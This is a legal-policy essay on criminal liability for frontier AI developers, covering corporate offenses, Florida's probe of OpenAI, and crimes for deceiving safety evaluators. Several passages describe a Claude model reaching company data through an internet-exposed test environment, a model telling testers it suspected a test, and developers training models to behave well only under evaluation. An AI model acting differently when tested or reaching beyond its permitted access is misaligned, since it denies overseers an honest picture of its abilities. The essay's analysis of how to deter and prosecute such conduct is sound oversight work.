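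He considered going further and dropping the defense. He accepts strict liability in tort, and in regulatory law for breaches such as a missed reporting deadline. He rejects it for serious crimes, partly because the US Supreme Court has mostly accepted it only where penalties are modest. Convicting a company that could show it had done everything right would also weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Strict liability would discourage useful work too. He argues that deterring some transport of nuclear waste does society little harm, whereas nobody can put a limit on the beneficial uses of AI. He adds that a strict liability offense would be harder to enact.

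After a conviction, a court could order the company to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, and could put it on probation while it built a compliance program under supervision. Slabe expects few convictions. He wants the offense to change how developers behave before anything goes wrong.

Its main weakness for catastrophic risk is that prosecutors can't act until the harm has occurred. Slabe mentions an American crime that avoids this problem, the willful failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, which was at the center of TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. A bank can commit that offense before anyone traces a particular loss to it. An AI version could punish a developer that willfully operated without a containment program, but prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, whereas Slabe's approach has the advantage of not requiring proof of a guilty mind.

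### Trying the offense on one intrusion

An Anthropic case is a good test of who would be guilty. A Claude model reached several hundred rows of a company's data because the test environment of Irregular, a contractor, was open to the internet.

Prosecutors could show that an AI system caused the intrusion, but whether it caused enough harm would depend on the threshold. The $1 billion threshold that state laws use to define a catastrophe would exclude the case. A threshold of $5,000 in losses, which can make an intrusion a felony under the main US hacking statute, might include it. Anthropic would meet the second element because it had developed the model and was using it internally. Irregular would not, because it had not developed Claude, even though it shared in the misunderstanding that left the environment open.

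The trial would then be about Anthropic's precautions. The company could argue that it had hired a specialist and reasonably believed the environment was sealed. Prosecutors would reply that it had not checked every route to the internet, a step it later acknowledged was valuable. The company later searched its records and published the results, which would count in its favor at sentencing but came too late to prevent anything. A jury that could not decide whether trusting the contractor was reasonable would have to convict.

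Hardly anyone would want a criminal trial over a few hundred rows of data. But a threshold high enough to exclude this case would also exclude most near misses, which are the best warnings a developer gets. The offense is therefore better suited to responding to serious damage than to enforcing containment.

### Must a company prove its own innocence?

Reversing the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is balanced. If jurors thought there was a 60% chance that the developer's precautions were unreasonable, they would have to convict under Slabe's rule but acquit under the ordinary one, because a 40% chance of innocence is far more than a reasonable doubt.

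English and American courts let legislatures shift the burden of proof to defendants to some extent. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the burden that British workplace safety law places on employers. The court reasoned that employers choose to run a business that others depend on for their safety, and that they know what precautions they took. It also took into account that the offense did not carry a prison sentence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let states require defendants to prove an affirmative defense, as long as the prosecution still proved every element of the crime.

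Critics of *Patterson* saw that a legislature could evade the presumption of innocence by moving elements of the crime into the defense. Slabe's offense is open to this criticism because fault appears only in the defense, so the state could prove both elements of the offense against a completely careful developer. This reversal of the burden of proof is easier to accept because the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison and chose to build the system. It would be much harder to defend if it applied to an engineer.

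A legislature could get most of the benefit with a smaller change. It could require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, such as test results, alerts and records of who approved what, so that the company could not defeat a prosecution by staying silent. Once the company had produced this evidence, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the precautions were inadequate.

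The other objection is that "reasonable precautions" is too vague. American courts may strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement, but they rarely do so merely because it requires a judgment of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld criminal antitrust charges because the law often makes a person's fate depend on estimating matters of degree correctly. The phrase would probably survive in court, but developers would learn little from it, since few people agree on how strong a sandbox needs to be.

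British law requires the government to publish guidance on the procedures companies can use to prevent such offences. For fraud, the guidance covers commitment by top management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence on associated people, training and regular review. Even so, a company finds out whether its procedures were good enough only when a jury decides. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, reported bribes it had discovered and argued at trial in 2018 that its simple controls suited its size, but the jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery. AI guidance could reduce this uncertainty by listing specific measures, such as an independent check of the sandbox before a model's hacking ability is tested, and stating that a company that took them would be presumed to have acted reasonably.

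### Officers who could have stopped it

If only the company is convicted, its leaders go free and its shareholders pay the fine. American law has one way to convict an officer who did not know about the offense. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped mislabeled and adulterated medicines. *United States v. Park* (1975) extended the reasoning to the head of a much larger business, John Park of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Food inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found more when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but the trial judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court held that an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though he can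 defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do either.

Applied to a frontier developer, the responsible corporate officer doctrine would make the chief executive guilty if her company released a model without a required evaluation, even if nobody had told her the evaluation was missing. This would give her a strong reason to make sure she was told. The doctrine is hard to object to when the penalty is $250, but it can also lead to jail. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose company's eggs had caused a *Salmonella* outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. An AI offense that carried years in prison should require proof that the officer was at fault as well as that she had authority over the decision.

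Workplace manslaughter laws require negligence. Slabe led the introduction of these offenses as a policy adviser in Australia. An officer there whose negligence causes a workplace death can face up to 25 years in prison, and a company can face fines in the tens of millions. In a small company, the person in charge is often also the person at fault. The first company convicted under Victoria's law, in 2024, was a small stone business whose director had been driving the forklift that killed a subcontractor.

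The United Kingdom requires more fault to convict a banker. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament made it a crime for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail. The manager must have been aware that the decision might cause the failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. A manager who fails to prevent such a decision can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

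The banking offense's requirements of awareness and gross fault describe the culpable AI executive well, who hears that a release might be catastrophic and approves it anyway. But the offense also requires that the bank fail, and prosecutors must show that the decision caused the failure. An AI offense copied from this one would apply only after the catastrophe. A legislature that wanted to prevent the catastrophe would have to keep the first two requirements and drop the requirement that the harm occur.

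The prosecution of Don Blankenship shows how an executive can be held criminally responsible for safety violations. He was chief executive of Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, not with the deaths, so they did not have to prove that any violation caused the explosion. They used his memos, recorded phone calls and the daily violation reports he received to show that he had put coal production ahead of compliance.

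In December 2015, a jury convicted him of the safety conspiracy, a misdemeanor, and he served one year in prison, the maximum. The jury acquitted him of felony charges that he had misled investors and regulators about safety, which could have meant about 30 years. The case suggests that prosecutors can convict the leader of a large company who manages by written instruction, as many leaders of AI companies do. It also shows how a legislature can undermine a well-designed offense by setting a penalty that bears little relation to the danger.

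### How often these offenses lead to convictions

| UK offense | In force since | Record by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate manslaughter | April 2008 | A few dozen convictions, mostly of small and medium-sized companies |
| Failing to prevent bribery | July 2011 | About four companies convicted; about eight reached deferred prosecution agreements |
| Reckless decision causing a bank to fail | March 2016 | No known prosecutions |
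| Failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion | September 2017 | No known convictions; first company charged in 2025 |
| Failing to prevent fraud | September 2025 | No known convictions |

The offenses may still deter despite the low numbers. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the fraud offense is new. The record on corporate manslaughter is more discouraging, because prosecutions have fallen short of the 10 to 13 additional cases a year that the government predicted. Prosecutors must show that the way senior management organized the company was a substantial element in a gross breach of the company's duty of care. This is easiest to show when one director runs everything, which is not the case at a frontier developer.

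The bribery offense has a better record against large companies because prosecutors do not have to find the responsible executive. Petrofac, an oil services group, pleaded guilty in 2021 and had to pay about £77 million. In 2022 the British subsidiary of Glencore, a mining and trading group, admitted both bribery and failing to prevent it. This record supports Slabe's choice of the bribery offense as a model for frontier developers over an offense that depends on tracing a failure to senior management. But most of the companies caught by the bribery offense settled, and an AI developer would probably try to do the same.

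### When should an engineer be liable for following orders?

Engineers are often the easiest defendants to find, because their names are on the code and in the logs. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped design software that cheated emissions tests, was sentenced in 2017 to 40 months in an American prison. Prosecutors charged the company's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, the following year, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

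A manager's order is generally no defense to an ordinary crime, but it does affect what an engineer knew and could have done. Suppose again that a developer releases a model without a required evaluation. An engineer who helped train the model and heard about the missing evaluation only afterward has done nothing wrong. Nor has one who objected in writing and took no further part after her manager overruled her. Punishing her for failing to stop the release would hold her responsible for a decision she did not make.

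The difficult case is the engineer who releases the model to the public on instructions, knowing that nobody has run the test. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must know what makes the plan criminal early enough to walk away. The engineer meets that condition, so a court could well convict her of helping her manager commit the offense.

Whether engineers should be guilty of the offense depends partly on what they would lose by refusing to take part. A senior AI researcher can usually find another job quickly, but a junior engineer whose right to live in the country depends on her employer has much more to lose, and her refusal might only mean that a colleague did the work instead. A legislature could reasonably limit the offense to people with authority to approve or stop a release and engineers who deliberately make the breach possible, for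 instance by disabling a control that blocks untested models. An engineer who believed that the company's lawyers had approved an exemption would not have the knowledge required for guilt.

Such a limit would also help prosecutors. Junior engineers are likely to be the best witnesses against their managers, and they can't refuse to testify on grounds of self-incrimination if what they did was not a crime.

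### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had used ChatGPT beforehand. Authorities say Ikner asked it how many victims it takes to get media attention and when the student union would be busiest, and that his last question was about his shotgun's safety (Central Florida Public Media, *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe*, 2026). Uthmeier later expanded the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose suspected killer had also used ChatGPT.

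The legal theory in Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI is aiding and abetting. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on user threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with organizational charts and lists of employees who worked on ChatGPT.

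The comparison with a person proves less than Uthmeier suggests. Just Security explains that a person normally aids and abets a crime only if their purpose is for it to succeed. Knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough. A librarian who answered the same questions without wanting anyone to be shot would not ordinarily be guilty of murder. So even if a court adopted Diamantis's rule and treated ChatGPT as OpenAI's employee, the court would still need a reason to infer that purpose.

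Two earlier prosecutions show what might make it a crime to provide a service that criminals use. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to evade moderation, and several went to prison or pleaded guilty. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security concludes that courts look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. ChatGPT's answers may have been detailed, but OpenAI offers the same service to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have no criminal plans, so the other two factors favor the company.

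OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT did not encourage harm and gave factual answers that were widely available online (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, told the public radio station WUSF that she would no more blame the chatbot than she would blame a carmaker when a driver commits manslaughter. The comparison is imperfect because a car doesn't answer questions about where to find a crowd. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, raised a more serious difficulty. If developers were liable for missing the signs of a planned crime, they would have to monitor their users and guess which of them were dangerous.

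Legal experts interviewed for Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, said recklessness or negligence would be more plausible charges than murder. Both are often misdemeanors. The law professor Matthew Tokson thought a strong case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognized the risk but did not take it seriously enough. That fits the history of such cases. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a Pinto fire that killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives had known about the flaw in the fuel tank. Brandon Garrett, another law professor, said regulation would be "a much more sensible system" than prosecution.

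In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed changing the law to make companies that own, control or distribute an AI product liable if it contributes to a crime. These would include any company with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in the state. Uthmeier also said his office was examining how much executives had known and how closely they had been involved, Perry (2026) reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*.

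The proposal would solve the attribution problem by making the AI's participation enough to implicate the company. But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If they had to prove neither, a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one, and a business that merely resold access to the model might be guilty too. Slabe's reasonable-precautions defense would protect the careful developer, and limiting the offense to companies that developed the model would protect the reseller.

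Florida's legislature cannot consider a bill before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session. Uthmeier filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, alleging that they misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and in late September he asked the judge to halt the company's development of new models until it had additional safety measures in place, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Ikner's own trial will not start until June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Florida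 has announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees.

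## Should deceiving or avoiding safety evaluators be a crime?

Prosecutors in Florida would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to succeed. Criminal intent is easier to prove when a developer lies about its safety tests, because falsifying a result is a deliberate act. Such lies also weaken milder safeguards such as fines, licenses and lawsuits, which depend on someone outside the company finding out what the model can do.

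### From forgery to staying small

Suppose a frontier developer invites an outside team to test whether a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer could change a failing score to a passing one. It could hide an internal test in which the model gave real help, or hand over a safer model than the one it plans to release. It could delete the logs if somebody later asked for them. It could also try to avoid testing rules altogether, by training the model with slightly less computing power than the legal threshold or by moving the work into a company too small for the law to cover.

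Changing a score is always a lie, but giving evaluators a different model from the one released may not be. Evaluators often agree to test an early version, or one with its safeguards switched off, so the difference deceives them only if the developer hides it. In April 2025, Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and released another. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have been clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. The ranking measured popularity rather than safety, but a developer could also submit one version for a test of weapons-related capabilities and release another.

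A model can also behave better in tests than in ordinary use without anyone at the company intending it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, its results may be misleadingly good. A developer that doesn't know about the problem, or that tells evaluators what it knows, isn't deceiving them. Deception occurs if the developer trains the model to recognize their tests, or discovers the difference and still assures them that the results reflect ordinary use.

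### What federal law already covers

The main American law against lying to the government is 18 U.S. Code § 1001. It carries up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly and willfully lies about a material fact in a matter within federal jurisdiction, or conceals one "by any trick, scheme, or device". Prosecutors use it regularly. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counts 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions in the 2026 fiscal year up to March.

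The offense also covers voluntary statements. The Commerce Department has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers since 2024, and a developer that gave the department's testers forged results would probably be committing a crime. Silence is harder to prosecute, because courts generally treat concealment as criminal only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. A developer that volunteered for a federal test and didn't mention its own alarming results might be safe from prosecution unless a statute, regulation or official form required it to report them.

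Other federal statutes protect investigations. Corruptly obstructing a pending agency proceeding carries up to five years in prison. Destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not yet begun. Both offenses depend on the person's purpose. OpenAI made the outside investigators' work harder when it deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the July 2026 activity, but that would be a crime only if somebody had meant to obstruct a federal matter, and nothing public suggests that.

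These laws give much less protection to a private evaluator such as METR. Lying to a private body can violate the false-statement law only if the lie concerns a matter over which a federal agency has authority. For example, according to the law firm Finch McCranie's *False Statements*, prosecutors typically use the law for false loan documents that involve federally insured money, even though borrowers give those documents to a lender. Private AI tests usually have no such connection to a federal agency.

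State law also leaves gaps. The bans on false statements in the state AI laws carry only civil penalties. New York makes it a felony to file a document with a public office knowing it is false and intending to defraud the state. That could cover a forged safety report, but not a lie told to a private evaluator over the phone.

Fraud law can apply no matter whom a developer lies to. Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through material lies. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors do not have to prove the defendant intended the victim to lose money. A developer that won a hospital's business with a forged safety result could therefore be guilty even if the hospital got a good model at a fair price.

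Investors have similar protection. The securities fraud offense in the federal criminal code (govinfo, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) carries up to 25 years in prison but covers only companies that have registered securities or must file public reports. Prosecutors can use an older law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, against people who lie to investors in an unlisted company. But all these offenses protect people's money, so a developer that fooled an unpaid evaluator and then gave its model away might not have defrauded anyone in the legal sense.

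| Conduct | During a federal agency's test | During a private, voluntary test |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying results | A crime if knowing and willful | A crime mainly if the lie also obtains money from customers or investors |
| Withholding a dangerous result | A crime if the developer had a legal duty to disclose it | Usually no crime, unless the silence is part of a fraud |
| Secretly supplying a different model | Probably a crime, as concealment by a trick or scheme | Often only a breach of contract |
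| Destroying records | A crime if meant to impede a federal matter | Usually no crime, unless meant to impede a federal matter |
| Staying below a legal threshold | Lawful if the developer reports the facts truthfully | Lawful if the developer reports the facts truthfully |
| A model behaving differently without the developer's intent | No crime in itself | No crime in itself |

### Volkswagen's two modes

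A well-known deception of environmental testers began in 2006, when Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, employees realized that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Engineers wrote software that recognized the official laboratory test by its published driving pattern. The car met the limits during a test but cut back its pollution controls on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

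Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In 2014 engineers improved the software by making it check the angle of the steering wheel, and the company told regulators that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems. That March, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some of the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. For the next 18 months, employees gave regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults.

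Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. The obstruction charge concerned destroyed documents. The company paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and accepted three years of probation and an outside monitor. It also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

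Individuals went to prison too. Oliver Schmidt, the former head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years and a $400,000 fine, according to JURIST's *Volkswagen Senior Manager sentenced after guilty plea to conspiracy and fraud* (2017). The engineer James Liang received 40 months. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers of fraud, DW reported. Two received prison terms, the longer one four and a half years, and two received suspended sentences. The verdicts were not final, and cases against 31 other defendants were still open, according to Daily Sabah.

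A developer that trained a model to recognize known safety tests, and to refuse dangerous requests only during them, would be doing what Volkswagen did with emissions tests. A model that learned to do this by itself would be a different case, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the detector on purpose and lied about it for years. The civil settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars in ordinary use, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. Evaluators could similarly test AI models after release, without telling the developer which accounts they were using. That would make it riskier for a developer to submit a safer model for testing than the one it releases.

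### The peanut certificates

Peanut Corporation of America deceived both its customers and its regulator. Its shipments came with certificates of analysis, which summarize laboratory results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, some certificates stated that the food was free of dangerous bacteria when nobody had tested it or when tests had found bacteria. The company also gave untrue or misleading answers to Food and Drug Administration officials who came to investigate.

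More than 700 people fell ill in a *Salmonella* outbreak in 2009, and officials linked nine deaths to it. Prosecutors charged Stewart Parnell, the peanut company's president, with defrauding his customers, selling contaminated and misbranded food, and obstructing justice. They never charged him with killing or sickening anyone, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015) points out. The jury convicted him on 67 of 68 counts, and he received 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, a food broker, received 20 years, and Mary Wilkerson, the plant's former quality manager, received five for obstruction. The judge took into account the customers' losses, which he put at more than $100 million for Stewart Parnell, and found that the brothers should have known they were creating a reckless risk of death or serious injury.

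An appeals court left both brothers in prison in August 2025. According to Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends* (2025), it said the evidence was enough to prove that Stewart Parnell had kept retesting contaminated product until he got a negative result. An AI developer could do the same with an unreliable evaluation. In an illustrative case, a single run of a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the runs are independent and the developer repeats the test ten times, the chance of at least one clean result is

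1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Developers can honestly repeat a test, because AI evaluations often contain faults that they need to fix. They are being deceptive if they report a run that raised no safety concerns and hide the others.

The peanut case is a helpful precedent for private testing because the false certificates passed from one company to another. But it fit easily into fraud law because the customers were buying the peanuts. An independent AI evaluator usually buys nothing from the developer, and the people its report is meant to protect may never have dealt with the developer or the evaluator.

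### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how much harder it is to prosecute silence. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, had to give information to the Federal Aviation Administration group deciding how much training pilots would need. Prosecutors alleged that in November 2016 he learned of an important change to a flight-control system called MCAS and deliberately withheld this from the group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the agency then removed all mention of MCAS from its report, so U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

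The indictment charged Forkner with two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. The aircraft-parts counts were dismissed before the trial, as FlightGlobal's *Former Boeing pilot found not guilty of defrauding US government* reports. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him of the rest because it did not find enough evidence that he had meant to deceive anyone. FLYING reported that one juror suggested the case was more a failure of communication by the company and its regulator.

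Boeing had admitted in January 2021 that it was responsible for two employees misleading the agency. The 2025 agreement that ended the prosecution required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for crash victims' families and safety measures, and let it choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reports. Families appealed against the dismissal of the charge. The Fifth Circuit found in March that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights, and held that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026), so Boeing has no conviction for the deception.

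Prosecutors had the engineers' code as evidence in the Volkswagen case and forged certificates in the peanut company's case, but the case against Forkner depended on what he had failed to say and why. An AI law that punishes silence should therefore specify which results developers must disclose, so that a jury does not have to work out what an employee ought to have mentioned.

### Making executives sign

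The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, makes it harder for executives to blame such failures on poor communication. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission must certify that each periodic financial report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing it doesn't meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is also willful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

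A similar AI law could require the chief executive and the head of safety to sign a statement before each major release. They would certify which tests the company had run, that it had run them on the released model or disclosed how the tested model differed, and that the report included every result the law required. They should not have to certify that the model is safe, because AI evaluators have no rules for judging safety comparable to the detailed rules accountants have for what counts as a fair statement of profits.

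But a signature does not prove that the signer knew the statement was false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud and testified against him. He said they had hidden the fraud from him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

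Sarbanes-Oxley forbids officers and directors to mislead an independent auditor in order to make the company's accounts misleading, and a willful violation can be a crime. Auditors are private firms, so this is perhaps the closest American precedent for protecting private AI evaluators. Congress protected auditors because investors rely on their reports.

British law relies less on proof that a manager knew of the lie. The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates social media, search engines and pornography sites, and Ofcom, the regulator, can formally demand information from companies. A company commits a crime if it knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is false in a material respect. Deliberately destroying the information, or encrypting it so that Ofcom cannot understand it, is also a crime. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager, who is also guilty if she failed to take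 all reasonable steps to prevent the offense. She has a defense if she did not know that the company had named her, or if she was not a senior manager when it committed the offense.

*Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*, by the law firm RPC, explains that directors are not criminally liable for every breach of the Act. Under the information offenses, lying or destroying evidence can lead to two years in prison, but failing to answer can lead only to a fine. Ofcom can also make a company pay for a report by an outside expert. The company's staff must help the expert, but the information offenses do not mention lying to the expert. An AI law that relies on private auditors would need to close this gap.

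An AI law could combine the two approaches by allowing prison for executives who sign statements they know are false, but only fines for managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent others from lying.

### A draft offense

The crime of knowingly deceiving a safety evaluator could have four elements:

1. A public authority, auditor or other independent evaluator is assessing a frontier model for catastrophic risk, and either the law requires the assessment or the developer intends to rely on it to show that the model is safe.
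2. The accused makes a false statement, falsifies a result, withholds a result that a statute requires developers to disclose, secretly supplies a different model, or destroys or alters records.
3. The deception is material, meaning that it could change the evaluator's conclusions or the safeguards the model receives.
4. The accused knows the facts that make the conduct misleading and intends to mislead.

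Prosecutors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, that the evaluator believed the lie or that anyone was hurt. The crime would therefore be an abstract endangerment offense, and some defendants would have lied about harmless models. The offense would still meet the harm test because a forged result removes the chance to add safeguards before a dangerous model reaches the public. The third element excludes lies that could not have that effect, such as a false claim about how long a test took when nothing depended on it.

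A ban on deceiving evaluators passes the wrongfulness test more easily than a ban on skipping evaluations. A developer that skipped the official evaluation because it had designed a stricter one could argue that it had acted responsibly. It could not say the same if it forged the official result, since it could have explained its objections openly. Competitive pressure doesn't excuse the deception either, because a rival's carelessness is not a reason to lie to an evaluator.

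Civil fines are also a weaker alternative here, because successful deception lowers the chance that the state will ever collect one. In the earlier example, skipping a test was worth $2 billion to a developer, and a 20% chance of a penalty required a fine of $10 billion. If forged results reduced that chance to 2%, the fine would have to be

$2 billion / 0.02 = $100 billion

Few companies could pay that, and the managers responsible certainly could not. Better audits would raise the chance of detection again, but the forger is trying to defeat those audits too. Prison is therefore easier to justify for deception than for most breaches of a safety rule. The last-resort test still favors a narrow statute, because federal law already punishes lies to federal testers and the new offense is needed mainly where the evaluator is private or works for a state.

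Prosecutors could prove some of these deceptions without settling how dangerous the model was. Evaluators could record a cryptographic hash of the model they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the released model had a different hash, investigators would know the file had changed, but they would still have to show that the change mattered and that somebody meant to hide it. Intent would remain the hardest element to prove, as it was in Forkner's trial.

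The offense could also discourage testing. A developer that fears prosecution for hiding bad results may prefer not to look for them, or may stop inviting outside evaluators. The law could require developers to run certain tests, but it would be harder to keep them inviting outside evaluators, since those invitations are voluntary. Limiting the crime to intentional deception should reassure most honest developers, and a developer could protect itself further by recording before the test how the test model differs from the one it plans to release.

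### Mistakes, late reports and smaller models

An engineer who uploads last month's model by mistake misleads the evaluators unintentionally. Convicting her of deception would condemn her for a lie she didn't tell and give her colleagues a reason to hide their own errors. But if she notices the mistake the next day and assures the evaluators that they have the right model, she is deceiving them, because she knows her statement is false.

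Late filing is usually even less serious. A late report may be entirely accurate, and a modest fine gives the company a reason to file on time. In September 2026, for example, Ofcom fined the pornography site Xgroovy £30,000 for not answering a formal information request on time, on top of £700,000 for failing to keep children from its content, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Delay should be a crime only when someone uses it to deceive, for instance by telling an evaluator that no results exist yet when they do.

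Avoiding a threshold is harder to classify because it is deliberate. A developer that stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 operations stays 5% below the state laws' threshold of 10^26, and may do so purely to escape regulation. But it has not lied, and it has built a smaller model than it might have, which is partly what the threshold encourages. If models below the threshold prove dangerous, legislators should change it, because a criminal court cannot fairly punish people for obeying a badly drawn rule.

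American banking law seems to support criminalizing the avoidance of safety evaluations, but the avoidance it punishes differs from training a smaller model to escape evaluation. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime even if the money was honestly earned. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that the customer knew such splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. A customer who deposits $15,000 in two parts still brings the bank the same amount and changes only what the authorities learn about it, whereas a developer that trains a smaller model changes the model itself.

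Training one large model and recording the work as two smaller projects would be closer to splitting a deposit. California's law counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute, so a developer that left it out would be miscounting. The state laws also count affiliates' revenue, which limits what a company can gain by moving its research into a subsidiary. If a company finds a structure that the rule does not cover and describes it truthfully, that is avoidance, and the remedy is to improve the rule. If it falsifies its training logs or hides who owns the subsidiary to mislead an auditor, that is deception, and the draft offense would apply.

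## Should deploying an untested model or defying a stop order be a crime?

A developer can also break safety rules without deceiving anyone. It might release a new model while openly admitting that it has not run the required evaluation, or leave a dangerous model running after an official orders it to switch the model off. Members of Congress have proposed fines for both, but the main federal bills reserve prison for people who defy an official decision.

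### What three bills would punish

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to design an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would have had to run the evaluation before deploying a frontier model and send the results to the office, which would have had up to 90 days to review the model. The office could have prohibited deployment if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks.

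Section 9 of Romney's bill set a maximum of 10 years in prison for anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model. Romney's bill came 19 months before the FRONTIER Act, although a commentator called the later bill's criminal penalty a first for frontier AI bills. Romney's bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

Under the 2024 bill, a developer that skipped the evaluation faced a civil fine of at most $1 million a day but no criminal charge. Releasing a model was a crime only if the office had prohibited it, and the office could not review a model, and so could not prohibit it, until the developer notified the office. A developer that failed the evaluation and released its model anyway therefore risked prison, while one that released its model without notifying the office did not. A law that copies this design should let the office prohibit a model whether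 or not the developer has submitted it.

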